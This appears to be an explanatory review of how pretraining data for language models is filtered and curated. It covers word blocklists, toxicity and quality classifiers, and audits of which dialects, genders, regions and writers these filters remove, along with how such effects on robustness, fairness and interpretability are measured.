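# Whether data curation for language model training changes robustness, fairness and interpretability, and how these effects are measured

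## How training text is selected, and what is measured afterwards

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. The training algorithm goes through a corpus, often trillions of tokens long, in batches. After each batch, it adjusts the network's weights so that the model gives the tokens in that batch a higher probability. The result is a base model. A later stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

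Training text comes mostly from the web, usually through Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected pages since 2008. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the archive held around 250 billion pages. Developers train on a small part of it. Data curation means choosing which documents to keep, remove, repeat or weight more heavily.

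Albalak and colleagues define data selection as a function $\phi$ that takes the raw collection $D_{raw}$ and an objective $f_{obj}$, and produces a training set $D = \phi(D_{raw})$ such that a model $M$ trained on $D$ does well on $f_{obj}(M)$. The function consists of a utility function, which gives each document a number, and a selection mechanism, which turns that number into a count of copies (none, one or several). The definition allows any objective, including resistance to attack or working equally well for speakers of different dialects. In practice, developers nearly always use accuracy on benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with known answers, and don't select for the model's other properties.

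### From web page to training document

Common Crawl stores web pages, such as forum threads, as HTML, with menus, login prompts and copyright notices around the main content, so the first step is to extract the text. How this is done affects benchmark scores. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained models of about a billion parameters on the output of three extractors and scored them on CORE, an average over 22 benchmark tasks on which 0 means random guessing and 100 a perfect result. Text from two dedicated extraction programs, resiliparse and trafilatura, led to scores of 24.1 and 24.5, compared with 20.7 for the text files that Common Crawl supplies.

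The next step is language identification. A small, fast classifier, usually built with the fastText library, estimates the probability that the thread is in English, and the developer sets a threshold. For the open corpus Dolma, the threshold was 0.5, which removed 61.7% of the web pages. The older corpus C4 used a different classifier and a threshold of 0.99. Albalak and colleagues point out that a lower threshold reduces the classifiers' bias against minority dialects such as African-American Vernacular English, so the choice of threshold is relevant to fairness.

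Rules then discard documents based on surface counts. Common rules remove a page if it has fewer than 50 words or more than 100,000, if one repeated line makes up over 30% of the text, or if it has more than one symbol such as "#" for every ten words. These rules take little compute but are imprecise. For example, a rule against near-uniform line lengths makes sense for computer code but would remove a good deal of poetry. Checking whether a rule helps is slow, because it requires inspecting what the rule removes or training a model without it.

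Our thread probably exists in several copies, because Common Crawl revisits sites and other sites copy them. Exact deduplication computes a short fingerprint (a hash) of every document and keeps one document per fingerprint. Finding near-duplicates requires a method such as MinHash, which breaks each document into short overlapping word sequences, keeps a small sample of their hashes, and compares the samples to estimate how much two documents share. Duplicates waste computation, and the more often a passage recurs, the more likely a model is to memorise it.

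*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Allen Institute for AI's open model, gives the number of documents left after each stage. Rules and language identification cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.8 billion. Removing exact duplicates left 12.8 billion, removing near-duplicates left 9.8 billion, and removing repeated passages left 9.7 billion. The final training mix drew on 3.15 billion distinct web documents, about one in eighty of those at the start.

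Toxicity filters have no fixed place in this order. Lists of blocked sites usually run early because they take very little compute; word lists and classifiers that score text as abusive, hateful or sexually explicit can come later. The site lists tend to remove little. In the recent *CuraWeb* pipeline (2026), deduplication cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and a list covering spam and adult sites then removed only a further 5.5%. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes most pretraining as using simple filters on addresses or profanity, which catch a small amount of harmful text. Some developers filter more extensively. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists automated removal of sexually explicit content and the scrubbing of sensitive personal data across the whole corpus. Albalak and colleagues complain that developers seldom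 publish any test of what such a filter does to the model.

The last step scores the surviving documents for quality. One tool for this is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$PPL(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

The quantity inside the brackets is the loss, the average negative log-probability of each token given the ones before it. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) gives a loss of about 10.8 for pure guessing, which is a perplexity of about 49,000, roughly the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The paper's best model reached a loss of 3.37, a perplexity of about 29.

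Perplexity filters and quality classifiers both judge quality by similarity to reference texts that someone chose. To filter by perplexity, a developer trains a small model on the reference texts, scores every candidate with it, and keeps the candidates with low perplexity. The CCNet pipeline did this with a simple model of Wikipedia, so text that doesn't read like Wikipedia, such as the bicycle thread with its slang and half-sentences, may well be filtered out. A quality classifier learns to tell the reference texts from ordinary web text, and the developer keeps the candidates it scores as closest to the reference texts.

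### The DCLM recipe

DataComp-LM (DCLM), a testbed in which researchers vary the data and keep the training code fixed, shows most clearly how much the choice of training text matters. Its raw pool holds 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text from before 2023. Li and colleagues built the DCLM-Baseline corpus from this pool. They extracted text with resiliparse, applied the rules of the earlier RefinedWeb corpus, removed duplicates, and then used a fastText quality classifier to keep the top 10% of what remained. When Mohri and colleagues ran the same code on a random sample of the pool, 13% of the tokens remained after the RefinedWeb rules and 2.1% after the whole pipeline.

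The classifier itself is simple. It works from single words and pairs of adjacent words, and it learned from 200,000 positive and 200,000 negative examples. The negatives were random documents from already cleaned web text. For the positives the team tried several sources, training a model of about seven billion parameters on each resulting corpus:

| Positive examples | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
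| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0 |

OpenHermes 2.5 is a set of synthetic instructions with answers, and ELI5 is a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam over 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25, so most of the MMLU column is close to noise. The CORE column is more informative, and its scores differ by up to 6.3 points depending only on the choice of positive examples. Keeping 20% of the text instead of 10% lowered the score by 2.3 points. In a separate comparison on smaller models, the fastText filter scored 30.2, perplexity filtering 29.0, and the same text with no quality filter 27.5.

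The positive examples that worked best are questions with helpful answers, and most of the tests are also questions, which is probably not a coincidence. Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for picking good training text, so in practice the benchmark score defines quality. They say the testbed does not yet cover fairness, multilinguality or safety, although an appendix reports some bias and toxicity tests on a finished model.

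Later work still judges data selection by capability benchmarks. *Olmo 3* tuned its data on a suite of 43 capability tasks and replaced the single quality cutoff with a curve that sets how often a document appears according to its quality score. In its published example, the bottom 40% of documents are removed and the top 5% appear seven times. *TBDFiltering* (2026) compares a new filter with a random sample of the same size on eight benchmark tasks. A filter could pass these tests even if it made models worse for some users or easier to attack.

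### Robustness, fairness and interpretability

Robustness is how well a model's behaviour holds up under adverse conditions, of which there are at least four kinds. Researchers usually test robustness to deliberate attack with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past the model's refusals. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Tampering means changing the weights after release, which anyone can do if the weights are public. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests whether filtering the pretraining data produces safeguards that survive tampering. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* tests a change that isn't hostile, measuring attack success after further training on school mathematics problems. Robustness to noise is how well the model handles corrupted input, measured for example by the drop in accuracy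 when typing errors are added to the questions. Robustness to unfamiliar text is how well the model handles kinds of writing that were rare in training, and researchers can measure it as the loss on held-out text from outside the sources that curation favoured.

A model can be robust in one of these senses and not in another, so the claim that filtering "improves robustness" means very little on its own. Mohri and colleagues use the word in a further sense, calling pretraining robust because large models tolerate junk in the training data. This tolerance is not evidence that a model can handle typing errors in a user's question.

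Demographic fairness is also measured in several ways. Representation is measured in the corpus, where a filter might keep 60% of the pages in one dialect and 30% in another. Stereotyped output is measured in the model. The CrowS-Pairs test, for instance, presents two nearly identical sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype more strongly, and records which one the model assigns a higher probability. Unequal performance is measured by comparing how well the model serves each group on the same task, a difference that averages can hide. If accuracy rises from 80% to 90% for one group and from 70% to 71% for another, the mean of the two rises by 5.5 points while the gap grows from 10 points to 19. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness evaluation, makes the same point about a system's helpfulness, which can improve on average while the gap for the worst-served group widens.

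Interpretability is how far people can read, explain and check a model's internal workings. When a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. One approach looks for readable units in these activations. For example, a sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses the activations as a few active features from a very large set, in the hope that each feature matches something a person can name. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders in curation itself, to label individual tokens for a filter aimed at medical knowledge.

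A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to test whether they carry some piece of information, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers shift the activations along the direction the probe learned and check whether the model's next sentence changes tense. Shifting activations to change behaviour is called steering.

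### Audits, training comparisons and the effect of a filter

Evidence about curation comes in two forms. A filter audit examines what a filter keeps and removes, and involves no training; *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) is a recent example. A controlled training comparison trains models that differ only in their data and compares how they behave. Let $A(D, s)$ be the model that a fixed training procedure $A$ produces from corpus $D$ with random seed $s$, and let $m$ be any measure of a model, such as attack success or the accuracy gap between two dialects. The effect of a filter $f$ on $m$, averaged over $S$ seeds, is then

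$$\Delta_m(f) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left[\,m(A(f(D), s)) - m(A(D, s))\,\right]$$

An audit describes how $f(D)$ differs from $D$. It doesn't measure either term inside the brackets, and inferring their difference from the audit can overestimate or underestimate it. A filter may remove half the pages in a dialect and still leave enough for the model to learn it well. Another may keep 10% of every group's text, which looks even-handed in an audit, but leave a group that already had little text with less than the model needs.

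Researchers settle for audits mostly because training models to compare corpora takes so much compute. Li and colleagues put one training run at their smaller seven-billion-parameter scale at 3,700 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Comparing two corpora with three seeds each would take 22,200 hours. A run at the smallest scale in their testbed, 412 million parameters, takes only 26 hours, so careful experiments tend to use small models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes experiments on pretraining data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback.

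### What else changes when the data change

The formula assumes that only the data differ. This is hard to achieve with a filter because it shrinks the corpus, and the total number of training tokens equals the number of unique tokens times the number of passes over them. Suppose a filter cuts a corpus from 100 billion tokens to 10 billion. If both models are trained for one pass over their own corpus, the filtered model gets a tenth of the training. Training it for ten passes equalises the totals, but it is then trained on every document ten times instead of once like the other model.

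Researchers get around this problem in several ways, each with a drawback. The DCLM testbed supplies a raw pool about 57 times larger than the training budget, so even a strict filter leaves roughly enough text for a single pass. Its results are therefore more relevant to developers with more text than computing power than to those running out of text. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) varies how often a specialist source is repeated while fixing the total amount of text for each model size. It fills the remainder with unrepeated web text, so the amount of web text changes too. In one of its filtering set-ups, *Deep Ignorance* replaces the removed documents with similar ones that passed inspection. This keeps the share of scientific text roughly constant but introduces documents that the unfiltered model may not have been trained on.

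The usual rule, from work in 2023, is that training on the same text for up to about four passes is nearly as good as training on fresh text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds that this number grows with the training budget per parameter. Small pilot runs can therefore be misleading. Albalak and colleagues note that a source seen once in a pilot run of 50 billion tokens would be seen twenty times in a run of a trillion. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) argues that the pilot and full run then fall under different regimes, even with identical proportions of each source.

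The effect of filtering can reverse as the computing budget grows. Mohri and colleagues trained models of many sizes, for many lengths of time, on a sample of 670 million tokens and five filtered versions of it. The unfiltered sample gave the highest loss of the six at low budgets and the lowest at high budgets, so they suspect that large enough models may need no filter. They compare the best loss each corpus can reach at any model size and training length. Most studies instead compare corpora at one fixed budget, which is also a legitimate comparison but can give the opposite result.

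Post-training is another kind of confound, because it may erase or enlarge a difference between two base models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) therefore compares filtered and unfiltered models both before and after post-training. Most people only use post-trained models, so a study that tests only base models can measure a real difference without showing whether users will encounter it.

Results also vary by chance. The random seed sets the network's initial weights and the order of the data, so two runs on the same corpus produce somewhat different models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares a three-billion-parameter model trained on artificial sequences before ordinary text with one trained on ordinary text alone. The comparison was repeated with three seeds. On a test of grammar, the apparent effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points,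 while the scores of the models trained only on ordinary text varied by 1.6 points. An experiment with a single seed could therefore have shown either a small harm or a modest gain.

Bias scores seem to vary more between training runs than accuracy scores do. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) varied the fine-tuning seed and measured cognitive biases, meaning human-like errors of judgement. The bias scores varied more than MMLU accuracy did, with some seeds close to zero and others much higher, though averaging over seeds recovered a stable pattern. *PolyPythias* (2025) tracks gender bias alongside accuracy across fifty pretraining runs, which few other projects have the resources for. Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments but acknowledge that they could not study run-to-run variation enough. A six-point gap on CORE is probably too large for this variation to explain,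 but a half-point gap on a stereotype test, from one run per corpus, is not.

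## Word blocklists and toxicity filters: whose text they remove

The simplest toxicity filter is a list of words, and the best-documented example comes from C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. Its developers made C4 from the Common Crawl pages of April 2019 to train T5, an early Google language model. They removed any page containing any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words" (*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, 2019). They also removed source code and placeholder text, because all three kinds of text seemed unlikely to help with the tasks they wanted to test, such as translation and summarisation.

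Shutterstock, a stock-image company, wrote the list to keep unwanted terms out of its search suggestions and recommendations. The notes to the list, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), call the choice of words subjective and give the test as "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That question is sensible for autocomplete but strange for a training corpus, because the list includes "sex", a word that many medical and legal pages need.

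### How one word removes a page

The C4 rule needs a single match and ignores context. Suppose listed words turn up at random at a rate of $q$ per word. A page of $n$ words then contains at least one of them with probability

$$P(\text{removed}) = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is one in 10,000, the rule removes about 4% of 400-word pages and 13% of 1,400-word pages, even though the long pages are no cruder than the short ones. If one commenter in a forum thread swears, the rule removes everyone else's comments too.

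Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published C4 with and without the blocklist step. The corpus has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens without the blocklist, and 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens with it. The blocklist therefore removed 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that stayed.

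Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some others contained hate speech, but others covered medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care. The list also affected T5's vocabulary, which the developers derived from the filtered text. The vocabulary has no token for "sex", so the tokenizer splits the word into "s" and "ex".

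### Dialects and identity terms in C4

Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model of dialect to measure how much of each variety of English the list removed. The model, trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data on race and ethnicity, estimates the probability that a page is in each of four varieties, and the researchers assigned each page to the most probable one. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English, 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, 6.2% in White-aligned English and 7.2% in a remaining "other" category.

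These differences are large, but the dialect model used to measure them may exaggerate them. The blocklist contains a reclaimed slur that is common among Black speakers. The filter removes every page with that word, and the word probably also makes the model more likely to label a page African American English. The model was also trained on tweets, which don't read much like web pages, and its labels can't establish with certainty who wrote a page.

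The blocklist also explains only part of the scarcity of African American English in C4. After filtering, 0.07% of documents were in the dialect. Given the 42% removal rate, the share would have been about 0.11% without the blocklist. Most of the shortage therefore existed before the blocklist was applied, whether because of the earlier rules, the crawl itself or how the dialect model classified web text. Deas (2025) found a share of at most 0.18% in each of twelve open corpora.

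For mentions of identity groups, Dodge and colleagues report pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a mention $m$ and removal $r$ occur together with how often they would by chance:

$$PMI(m, r) = \log\frac{P(m, r)}{P(m)\,P(r)} = \log\frac{P(r \mid m)}{P(r)}$$

A high value means the list removes pages with that mention more often than pages overall. The measure ranks groups but does not give their removal rates. Among 22 search patterns for gender, sexuality, race and religion, the words for sexual orientations scored highest. These included "heterosexual", so the list seems to catch vocabulary around sex in general, although the loss matters more for groups with less text. The team also read a random sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". In that sample, 22% of the documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive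 nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

### Seven filters on the same text

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters on the same text. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents from the August 2024 Common Crawl, found the people named in them, and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata. Their "post-colonial" category covers people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people, and two thirds of those mentions were of Western men.

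Two of the filters are word lists, one from Shutterstock and one from Hatebase, a database of hate terms. Three are toxicity classifiers: Perspective, profanity-check, and the fastText classifier used to build Dolma. The last two are quality classifiers that keep text resembling Wikipedia or OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removes.

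| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Hatebase list | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Perspective | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| profanity-check | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| fastText toxicity | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Quality (Wikipedia) | 12.7 | 15.1 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
| Quality (OpenWebText) | 33.1 | 44.6 | 33.4 | 42.6 |

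The five harm filters remove mentions of women more often than mentions of men of the same origin in nine of ten comparisons, and the tenth is a tie. There is no such pattern for origin. Only the Hatebase list clearly removes more mentions of post-colonial people, and the Shutterstock list removes fewer. Pornography accounts for some of the gender gap. "Pornographic actor" is the most common occupation among Western women whose mentions the harm filters flag, but it is not in the top five for Western women overall. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text isn't necessarily bad.

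The rates are low partly because they count single sentences. A rule like C4's, which drops the whole page, would remove more. The sample also includes only people famous enough to be in Wikidata, so it doesn't measure how much text about everyone else is removed.

The filters differ in what they flag as harmful. The most common matches for the Shutterstock list are sexual words, while those for the Hatebase list include "slave", "blacks" and even "married to". Profanity-check flags only 35.8% of the sentences that the fastText classifier flags. Perspective flags 459 sentences, compared with 2,155 for profanity-check and 2,649 for fastText, so switching classifiers changes both how much text is removed and which text.

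Quality filters are not a substitute for harm filters. The Wikipedia classifier keeps 85% of all sentences but 90.5% of those that a harm filter had flagged. For the OpenWebText classifier, the figures are 55% and 69.3%. Quality filtering therefore increases the proportion of flagged sentences, by roughly a quarter in relative terms with the OpenWebText classifier.

It is hard to tell how closely these seven filters resemble those used for current models. Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers had become less open about filtering. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 mention no strategy for removing harmful pretraining text.

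### Flag rates for gender and region

A June 2026 audit compares four pretraining filters with three guardrails on Common Crawl sentences that mention a gender or a region of origin. The earlier benchmark looked at named people rather than words for groups. The filters are the Shutterstock and Hatebase lists, Dolma's toxicity filter, and HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language. Guardrails are separate models that check an assistant's conversations for unsafe content while people use it, and developers don't normally use them to select training text.

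The flag rate is the percentage of a group's sentences that a system flags. The rate ratio is the group's flag rate divided by that of a reference group, so a ratio of 1 means the system flags both groups' sentences at the same rate.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Ratio | Men | Women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 1.58 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 1.30 |
| Dolma filter | 23.0 | 20.5 | 0.89 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 1.09 |
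| Hatebase list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 0.61 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | 0.1 | 0.2 | – |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 1.77 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 1.55 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 1.46 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 1.38 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 1.57 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 1.34 |

The researchers' figures show that the guardrails and the Shutterstock list over-flag marginalised groups, at least transgender people and women. The figures do not support the researchers' conclusion that all the filters do so. Of the other three filters, Hatebase flags mentions of transgender people less often, and two show little difference. The guardrails Llama-Guard and MD-Judge, however, flag non-binary mentions slightly less often than mentions of men.

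The absolute rates are far too high to be removal rates for ordinary web text. The Shutterstock list flags 47.3% of the sentences about men here, but it removed at most 4.2% of any group's mentions in the earlier benchmark and only 7.6% of whole pages in C4. The sentences must come from a pool already rich in flagged text. A pool of sentences that at least one of the seven systems had flagged would fit these rates. The four filters alone can't have flagged every sentence, because their rates would then add up to at least 100% for every group. For cisgender mentions they add up to 77.3%, so at least 22.7% of those sentences passed all four.

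A pool like that can also distort the ratios. Suppose two groups have 1,000 sentences each, and the Shutterstock list flags 40 in each group, a removal rate of 4%. Other systems flag 10 more sentences in one group and 40 more in the other. The pools then hold 50 and 80 sentences, of which the list flags 80% and 50%. The ratio of these rates is 1.6, the same as for transgender and cisgender mentions, even though the list removes the same share of both groups. The selection could also hide a real difference, so the true ratio may be higher or lower than 1.6.

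Sampling error also affects the rates for small groups. The figures for genderfluid and gender-nonconforming mentions are all multiples of 1/55, which suggests a sample of 55 sentences. If so, the Shutterstock rate of 61.8% has a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 73%, which is from just above 1 to about 1.55 times the rate for men.

Such an interval assumes that the sentences are independent. Web text often violates this assumption because sites copy each other and repeat their own phrases, and the audit's figures for Central America look like an example. The Shutterstock list flags 99.3% of Central American mentions, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama-Guard 95.9%, while the Hatebase list flags 0.2%. Since at least one sentence must have matched the Hatebase list, a rate of 0.2% implies at least 400 sentences. It is unlikely that nearly all of 400 unrelated sentences about Central America would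 contain a word from a list of obscenities. A few phrases repeated across adult sites would explain why so many sentences contain sexual vocabulary and so few contain hate terms. This is an inference, since the tables of rates list neither the matched words nor the number of distinct pages. Recomputing the rates after removing near-duplicates would test it. Until then, 99.3% is not a reliable estimate of how much text about Central America a filter removes.

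### Would people have kept the text?

Two annotators, both interns on the project, also read 500 of the audit's sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information. For example, the Dolma filter flags a sentence about how a doctor examines a wart. The systems also missed text that the annotators marked for removal, such as marketing for sex webcams that all four filters passed.

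The 88.5% figure seems to contradict the manual check in C4, where most of the removed "lesbian" and "gay" pages were offensive or sexual, probably because the annotators were answering different questions. Dodge and colleagues asked whether a page was offensive or sexual, while the later annotators weighed the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it. The later annotators could therefore keep sexual text, such as an advertisement for call girls, which they kept because sex workers might otherwise go unrepresented.

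The annotators also agreed with each other only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46. Kappa corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If both annotators kept about 90% of the sentences, chance agreement would be 82%, and a kappa of 0.46 would mean that they agreed on about 90% of all sentences. But each would have removed only about half of the sentences that the other wanted to remove. The sample also over-represents sentences on which the systems disagreed. Text that every system flags is probably worse than text that only one flags, so in practice people might keep well under 88.5% of what filters remove. The result is decent evidence that filters and people often disagree, but only weak evidence for any particular error rate.

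### The case for filtering

Raw web text contains a lot that few developers would want. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) reports that, in a classification of three million web pages, 4.1% of those from Common Crawl were toxic, more than half of them because of sexual content. The share was 2.11% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb, a newer filtered corpus. C4's filtering rules together may therefore have cut the toxic share by about half, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the blocklist. A word list also takes little compute to run, and anyone can look up why it removed a page, which is rarely possible with a classifier.

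Fairness can also be a reason to filter. Of the pages removed from C4 that mentioned "lesbian", 78% were offensive or sexual. Restoring them all would give a model more text containing the word, but most of that text could teach it to associate lesbians with pornography. A filter that could distinguish debates about marriage from pornography would be better than removing or restoring all the pages. Dodge and colleagues recommend against blocklists altogether, because whether a word is offensive depends on who says it and to whom. Stranisci and Hardmeier suggest using filters to guide human reviewers.

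Dodge and colleagues also state that models will perform poorly on text from and about minorities as a direct consequence of the removals, but they didn't train models to test this. In C4, the blocklist cut the share of African American English from about 0.11% to 0.07%. An audit can't show whether a model trained on the larger share would perform any better on the dialect. That might depend less on how many pages were removed than on whether they were conversations or spam.

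## Quality classifiers: which writers, places and dialects they keep

C4's blocklist removed less than a tenth of its pages. Quality classifiers usually remove far more. The one in the DCLM recipe, for example, discards 90% of the text that reaches it. A classifier that gives some groups' writing lower scores can therefore change the make-up of a corpus much more than a word list can.

### How reference texts become a definition of quality

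For its 2020 model GPT-3, OpenAI used a quality classifier based on logistic regression. The classifier represents each document as a list $x$ of counts of words and short word sequences. Training finds a weight for each count, so that

$$P(\text{high quality} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for the reference texts and close to 0 for ordinary web pages. If the training examples contain equal amounts of both, $w \cdot x + b$ estimates the logarithm of how much more likely the document is to be a reference text than an ordinary page. Nobody tells the classifier whether a page is accurate or well written. A word gets a positive weight if it is more common in the reference texts, whether that is because their authors write well or because they write a lot about elections.

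A quality classifier can favor shorter or longer texts, depending on its reference set. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a classifier whose reference set was OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with answers. Those texts were shorter than ordinary web pages, so the classifier gave short texts higher scores. A replica of the GPT-3 filter gave higher scores to longer texts when it was applied to opinion articles by American high school students. Doubling an article's length was associated with a score 9 percentage points higher.

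### School newspapers

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, built a replica of the GPT-3 filter to find out whose writing it would keep. Their reference texts were Wikipedia, OpenWebText and Books3, a large collection of e-books. These sources draw on a fairly narrow set of authors. In OpenWebText, for example, 1% of the websites supply 75% of the documents, and British and American news sites are the most common.

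To compare writers from different backgrounds within one genre, the team collected 910,000 articles that 1,410 US high school newspapers published between 2010 and 2019. They matched the schools to census data and national school statistics, and then regressed each school's average score on its characteristics. The regression covered 968 schools. These are the statistically significant effects:

| Difference between schools | Difference in average score (percentage points) |
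|---|---|
| County entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −6.9 |
| All local adults have a degree instead of none | +5.9 |
| Local home values twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. One school might be in an entirely urban county where 60% of adults have degrees, and another, with a quarter as many students, in an entirely rural county where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much. Based on the coefficients, the urban school would score about 12.5 points higher.

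The regression explains only 14% of the variation between schools, though, and it can't separate characteristics that tend to occur together. When the team added the racial make-up of the schools, home values were no longer significant, and the shares of Black and Hispanic students had no significant effect. When they added the 2016 Republican vote share instead, it had a strong negative effect, and neither home values nor rurality remained significant. The data are stronger evidence of a general link between filter score and social advantage than of any particular cause.

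The students' choice of topic made a bigger difference. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food, and an article about sports scored 25 points higher. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower.

The filter's scores have little to do with quality as people usually judge it, which weakens the argument that schools with more resources score higher because they publish better journalism. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets. On 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, the filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The essay question mattered far more, with essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scoring 67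 points above those on the baseline question. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning fiction and non-fiction, and lower than amateur fan fiction.

### Self-descriptions on ten million websites

School newspapers are a small and unusual part of the web. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used the "about" pages of ordinary websites to learn about their authors. They found 10.3 million sites with such pages in Common Crawl and paired each "about" page with another page from the same site. From the "about" page they extracted a topic, whether the site belonged to a person or an organisation, and, where possible, a country and the person's social roles. A language model identified roles from statements such as "I am a designer". Software that recognises place names found a country for 63% of the sites, and a manual check found it was about 91%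 accurate.

The team then ran ten filters on the other pages. Four were quality classifiers that differed only in their reference texts, one measured perplexity under a model of Wikipedia, one was a set of rules on length, repetition and symbols, and four were language identifiers. For the classifiers, the team simulated a strict filter that keeps the top 10% of pages and a lenient one that removes the bottom 10%. A role whose pages scored like the average page would have a rate of 10% in both columns of this table.

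| Reference texts | Role with the most pages kept (strict) | Role with the most pages removed (lenient) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText and Books3 | correspondent, 38% | home inspector, 33% |
| OpenWebText | game developer, 43% | home inspector, 31% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | correspondent, 32% | quilter, 25% |
| Wikipedia | laureate, 35% | wedding planner, 21% |

The roles that the quality filters favor closely match the content of their reference texts. Reddit users link to a lot of material about games and software, and Wikipedia has many articles about prize-winners. The filters also had a small but significant tendency to give higher scores to pages by people in more prestigious occupations.

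Lucy and colleagues found that individuals did better than organisations on every filter, and on nearly all of them even within the same topic. They had predicted the opposite, because organisations can pay for editing. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. The team also found no significant relationship between a country's filter scores and its gross domestic product.

The clearest gaps between regions came from the language identifiers. One, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. The identifiers sometimes mistook English text containing foreign names for another language, though some pages did mix languages. Asia still had the lowest scores on all four identifiers when the team controlled for topic and length. Language identifiers may therefore remove English pages by a writer in Seoul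 before a quality classifier scores them.

A definition of quality developed for English can also affect which text is kept in other languages. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) translated web pages from 100 languages into English, scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which rates educational value, and trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on data selected by this network scored 61.6% on CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge, compared with 61.4% for a model trained on data selected by the strongest existing multilingual filter. When the network learned only from English pages, the score was 59.3%.

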